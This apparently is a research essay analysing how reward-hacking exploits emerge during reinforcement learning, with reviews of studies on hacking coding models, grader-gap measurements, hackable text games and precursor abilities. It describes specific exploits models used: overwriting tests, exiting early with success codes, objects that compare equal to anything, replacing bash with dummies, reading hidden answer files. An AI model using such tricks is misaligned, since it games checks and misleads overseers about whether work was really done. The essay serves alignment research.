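If finding one exploit makes others easier to find, the gaps between discoveries should shrink. Suppose there are ten undiscovered exploits, each with a 0.1% chance of discovery per step. If those chances stay fixed, the average wait for the next discovery is about 1,000/n steps when n exploits are left. If each discovery adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance for every remaining exploit, the average wait after j discoveries is about 1,000/(n(1 + j)) steps.

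| Exploits already found | Wait if discoveries are independent | Wait if each discovery helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| 2 | 125 steps | 42 steps |
| 4 | 167 steps | 33 steps |
| 6 | 250 steps | 36 steps |
| 8 | 500 steps | 56 steps |
| 9 | 1,000 steps | 100 steps |

When discoveries are independent, the gaps between them grow because fewer exploits remain. The gaps grow even faster if some exploits are easier to find than others, since the model tends to find the easy ones first. When each discovery makes the next one easier, the gaps shrink, but only until about half the exploits have been found. A better measure is the wait for the next discovery multiplied by the number of exploits left. It stays at 1,000 when discoveries are independent and falls from 1,000 to 100 when each one makes the next easier. However, developers rarely know how many exploits are left.

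Shrinking gaps between exploit onsets can also be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues planted one bias per run, so learning one exploit could not have helped the model find another. The last two of their six onsets were still 18 steps apart, the smallest gap. If all six exploits had appeared in one run with the same timing, a developer might have concluded that the model was getting better at finding them.

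To guard against this, developers can predict each exploit's onset before training and check whether later exploits take off earlier than predicted. The exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues is one way to make these predictions, but the predictions aren't exact. In six runs with two seeded patterns, the first onset came at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step. No other exploit had taken off before it in those runs, so an onset a third earlier than predicted isn't good evidence that a previous exploit sped it up.

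### Skill, difficulty and the task mix

A model that gets better at coding may find exploits faster without becoming more inclined to cheat. Replacing the program that runs shell commands takes more skill than printing "All tests pass", and a model may become able to carry out several difficult exploits at about the same time. Developers can check for this by telling each checkpoint exactly how to carry out an exploit. If early checkpoints fail despite the instructions and later ones succeed, growing skill may explain why the exploit didn't appear sooner.

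Harder tasks can have a similar effect. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of maths problems. In seven pairs, hacking took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The advantage of an accepted exploit was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems, where fewer other responses earned a reward. If a curriculum moves from easy to hard problems, several exploits could therefore start to spread quickly soon after the change.

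The gaps can also shrink if the developer starts giving the model more tasks with loopholes, because the model then samples each exploit more often. Keeping the task mix and difficulty fixed removes both problems. A control run on the same tasks with the loopholes closed shows how much coding skill would have grown anyway.

### Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b

Most experiments on reward hacking use one to three loopholes, which makes it hard to study a growing collection of exploits. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on many hackable coding environments. Some already existed, such as SWE-Fixer, and others were built to require different exploits. They used only reinforcement learning and did not tell the models about the hacks beforehand.

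In one of the new environments, the tests varied from task to task to prevent any single exploit from working everywhere. The models overwrote tests, printed the expected outputs, made the test program exit early with a success code, and created objects that compared as equal to anything. When asked to write a compression algorithm, a model saved the data to a file, returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and later read the original from the file. Both models also found an exploit that worked on every task, which was to replace programs such as bash, which runs shell commands, with dummies that always reported success. This exploit hadn't become dominant when training ended, though Yudelson and Ivanov think it might have with more training.

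The trained models also hacked more often in environments they weren't trained on, including a chess game against the Stockfish engine and the non-coding tasks in School of Reward Hacks. In one held-out environment, the intended exploit was to get more processors than the rules allowed. Hacking there rose steadily over training, but the model mostly used a different exploit, calculating answers before the timer started.

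A general tendency to hack would produce a steady rise in hacking on unseen tasks, but such a rise doesn't rule out a mixture of separate exploits. The environment allowed more than one exploit, and the model may have become better at exploits it had learned elsewhere. Without a separate rate for each method, the rise is as ambiguous as any other aggregate curve.

Transfer was also uneven. The trained models failed in an environment called log_hacks, although it resembled some of their training tasks. In a maze environment, they rarely searched the file system for the code that computed the reward, but they exploited the code when they found it. More generally, they tended to try the first exploit they thought of and then stop.

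Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a toolkit of strategies and "some light drive to use these hacks", rather than a general disposition. They argue that a strong drive to seek reward should have produced fairly even gains wherever the reward could be gamed.

A general tendency to hack can also produce uneven gains across environments, so such gains are weaker evidence of separate exploits than they may seem. If the tendency adds 2 to the log-odds of hacking in every environment, a rate of 50% rises to 88%, while a rate of 1% rises only to 7%. The transcripts are stronger evidence, because they show that the models often failed to look for exploits they were willing to use.

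The researchers also offer other explanations. The models may not have been capable enough to generalise further, the training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and a small penalty for long responses may have discouraged exploration. Almost all the tasks involved software engineering, so the models may have learned exploits that work only on such tasks. Kimi was harder to train and never found a hack in SWE-Fixer.

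The variety of exploits could have prevented a general tendency to hack. A model with a few hacks that always work might come to treat itself as a reward hacker, whereas many different hacks might teach it only separate techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this explanation but call it somewhat post hoc.

They also looked for broader misalignment, such as sabotage or cooperation with malicious users, and found essentially none. Commenters on their post suggested that safety training during reinforcement learning might separate hacking from malicious behaviour, or that the models' training data described coding agents that cheat but are otherwise harmless. Another commenter pointed out that several earlier attempts to produce broad misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished. These explanations concern whether hacking spreads to other bad behaviour, and a model could have a strong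 general tendency to cheat graders without any tendency towards sabotage.

### Finding an exploit and using it

The maze results suggest splitting a hacking rate into two parts:

hacking rate = chance of finding an exploit × chance of using it once found

If training makes a model use the exploits it notices 90% of the time instead of 30%, its hacking rate triples on tasks where it already notices an exploit and stays at zero on tasks where it never looks for one. The model's willingness to use exploits could rise smoothly and apply to all of them, while its chance of noticing an exploit jumps as it learns particular tricks.

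In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the second factor. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The "grader gap" is the percentage of the first copy's answers that use comprehensions minus the percentage for the second copy. It is 100 points if the model always follows the grader's preference and −100 if it always follows the leadership's.

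The researchers tested two hacking models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained from GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5. These are apparently Yudelson and Ivanov's models. The GPT-OSS hacking model had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for Kimi.

A 53-point increase seems hard to reconcile with a weak drive to hack, but the model didn't have to discover the grader's preferences because the documents had already described them. Both results make sense if training made GPT-OSS much more willing to please a grader without making it much better at discovering how to fool one. The grader gap may also overstate the willingness to hack, since choosing a coding style is less serious than cheating.

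Højmark and colleagues also tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the accompanying paper, reports an upward trend on some coding and alignment tasks. This is the most direct evidence for a general tendency that grows during reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure hacking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can hack through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering what the grader rewards. A model that does consider this may behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

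Other experiments found transfer between very different kinds of gaming. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a displayed payoff, such as a balance or score, at the expense of the real task, even in areas outside its training.

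These results suggest that exploits are not fully separate. They don't show whether hacking rose everywhere at once or only after particular discoveries, because showing that requires measurements throughout training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives some support for a mixture of separate exploits and a general tendency. It describes an experiment in which models trained on progressively more exploitable tasks, and success at the easier forms of gaming made later exploitation more likely.

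Liu and colleagues did test several checkpoints. After training only on simulated regulations based on real laws, their model found loopholes in two unseen sets of invented regulations. On each set, the best checkpoint found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on those sets. Choosing the best of several checkpoints exaggerates the advantage, but the model had clearly learned something that helped it find new loopholes.

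### Hack-Verifiable TextArena

A first hack can also make later hacks more likely without any training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* introduces a set of text games, *Hack-Verifiable TextArena*, that includes Wordle, in which the player guesses a five-letter word. The researchers hid the answer in a file that the model could open, and let the model play ten games in a row with a memory of the earlier ones. They ran 20 such series each for GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

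The models often played several games before their first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always did so again, and the researchers call hacking "addictive". The weights never changed, so the models learned this from the memory. This pattern resembles the third account, but it can't show that the same thing happens in reinforcement learning.

Differences between the series could also produce a high hacking rate after an earlier hack. Suppose the model hacks in 90% of games in a quarter of the series and in 2% of games in the rest. The overall rate is 24%, but the rate immediately after a hack is about 85%, even though no game affects the next. However, most of the series with frequent hacking would then start with a hack. The delay before the first hack suggests that something changed during the series.

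That change may have happened simply because the model learned where the answer was. After that, opening the file again is easier than solving the puzzle. A better test of a general tendency would switch to a different exploit after the first hack, or give the file's location to a model that hasn't hacked.

Results from the full set of games show little sign of a single tendency behind every exploit. Across the twelve models tested, the correlation between the rate of reading hidden solutions and the rate of exploiting planted bugs is about 0.01. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of series. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and a weak model may trigger a bug by accident. The comparison also covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether the two rates would rise together within one training run.

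### A smooth precursor to hacking

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, or PRIME, looked for changes in a model before hacking became common. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests had three known weaknesses. They showed each checkpoint the same set of solutions and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5.

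The three abilities appeared in order. The model's judgements of correctness crossed the chosen threshold near step 27, its predictions of what the tests would accept near step 47, and its explanations of exploits near step 103. The hacking rate did not reach a sustained 25% until near step 164.

To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three questions into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score reached only 25%.

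This comparison accounts for the current hacking rate but not for the training step. Scores and hacking both rise during training, so a checkpoint with a high score may just be later in the run and closer to onset. Comparing checkpoints from the same step in different runs would show whether the score helps predict onset beyond what the training step already predicts.

At about step 180, the researchers also changed the reward to close two of the three loopholes in three copies of the model. Within 60 steps, the remaining exploit accounted for 85% to 91% of hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using the exploit more. But all three loopholes had been open for 180 steps, so the model may already have learned the exploit it switched to.

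Another copy trained for 80 steps with a reward on which the exploits didn't work. Hacking fell from 40% to 3%, while the combined score barely changed. When the original reward returned, hacking climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The researchers say this fits their view that the underlying ability had survived. But hacking restarted from 3% rather than near zero. Under the growth law for standardised advantages, an exploit starting at 3% reaches 25% about seven times sooner than one starting at 0.1%. The fast return therefore doesn't require a general ability to exploit graders.

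There is better evidence that the precursor contributes to hacking. When the researchers removed the patterns of internal activity associated with the three abilities, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%.

A smooth precursor would challenge the idea of discrete discoveries if it developed before the model had earned any reward from hacking. In an example from the paper, by step 40 the model had submitted an object that compares as equal to anything, and the tests had accepted it. The model treated this solution as correct at the time, and only later checkpoints identified it as wrong. So at least one exploit had appeared more than 120 steps before the hacking rate reached a sustained 25%, and early rewards for it may have helped produce the precursor.

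The precursor may not be smooth in a single run either. The 40-step lead comes from curves averaged over runs, and the score combines many example hacks. The score could rise gradually even if the model came to understand each exploit suddenly, at different times in different runs.

The precursor is also compatible with discrete discoveries because each exploit still needs a first rewarded use. Gradually learning what graders accept may only make a model more likely to try one. To find out whether this learning is general, researchers could leave one kind of exploit out of training and test whether the model still gets better at explaining it. They could then make that exploit possible and see whether it becomes common sooner than in a model without the precursor.
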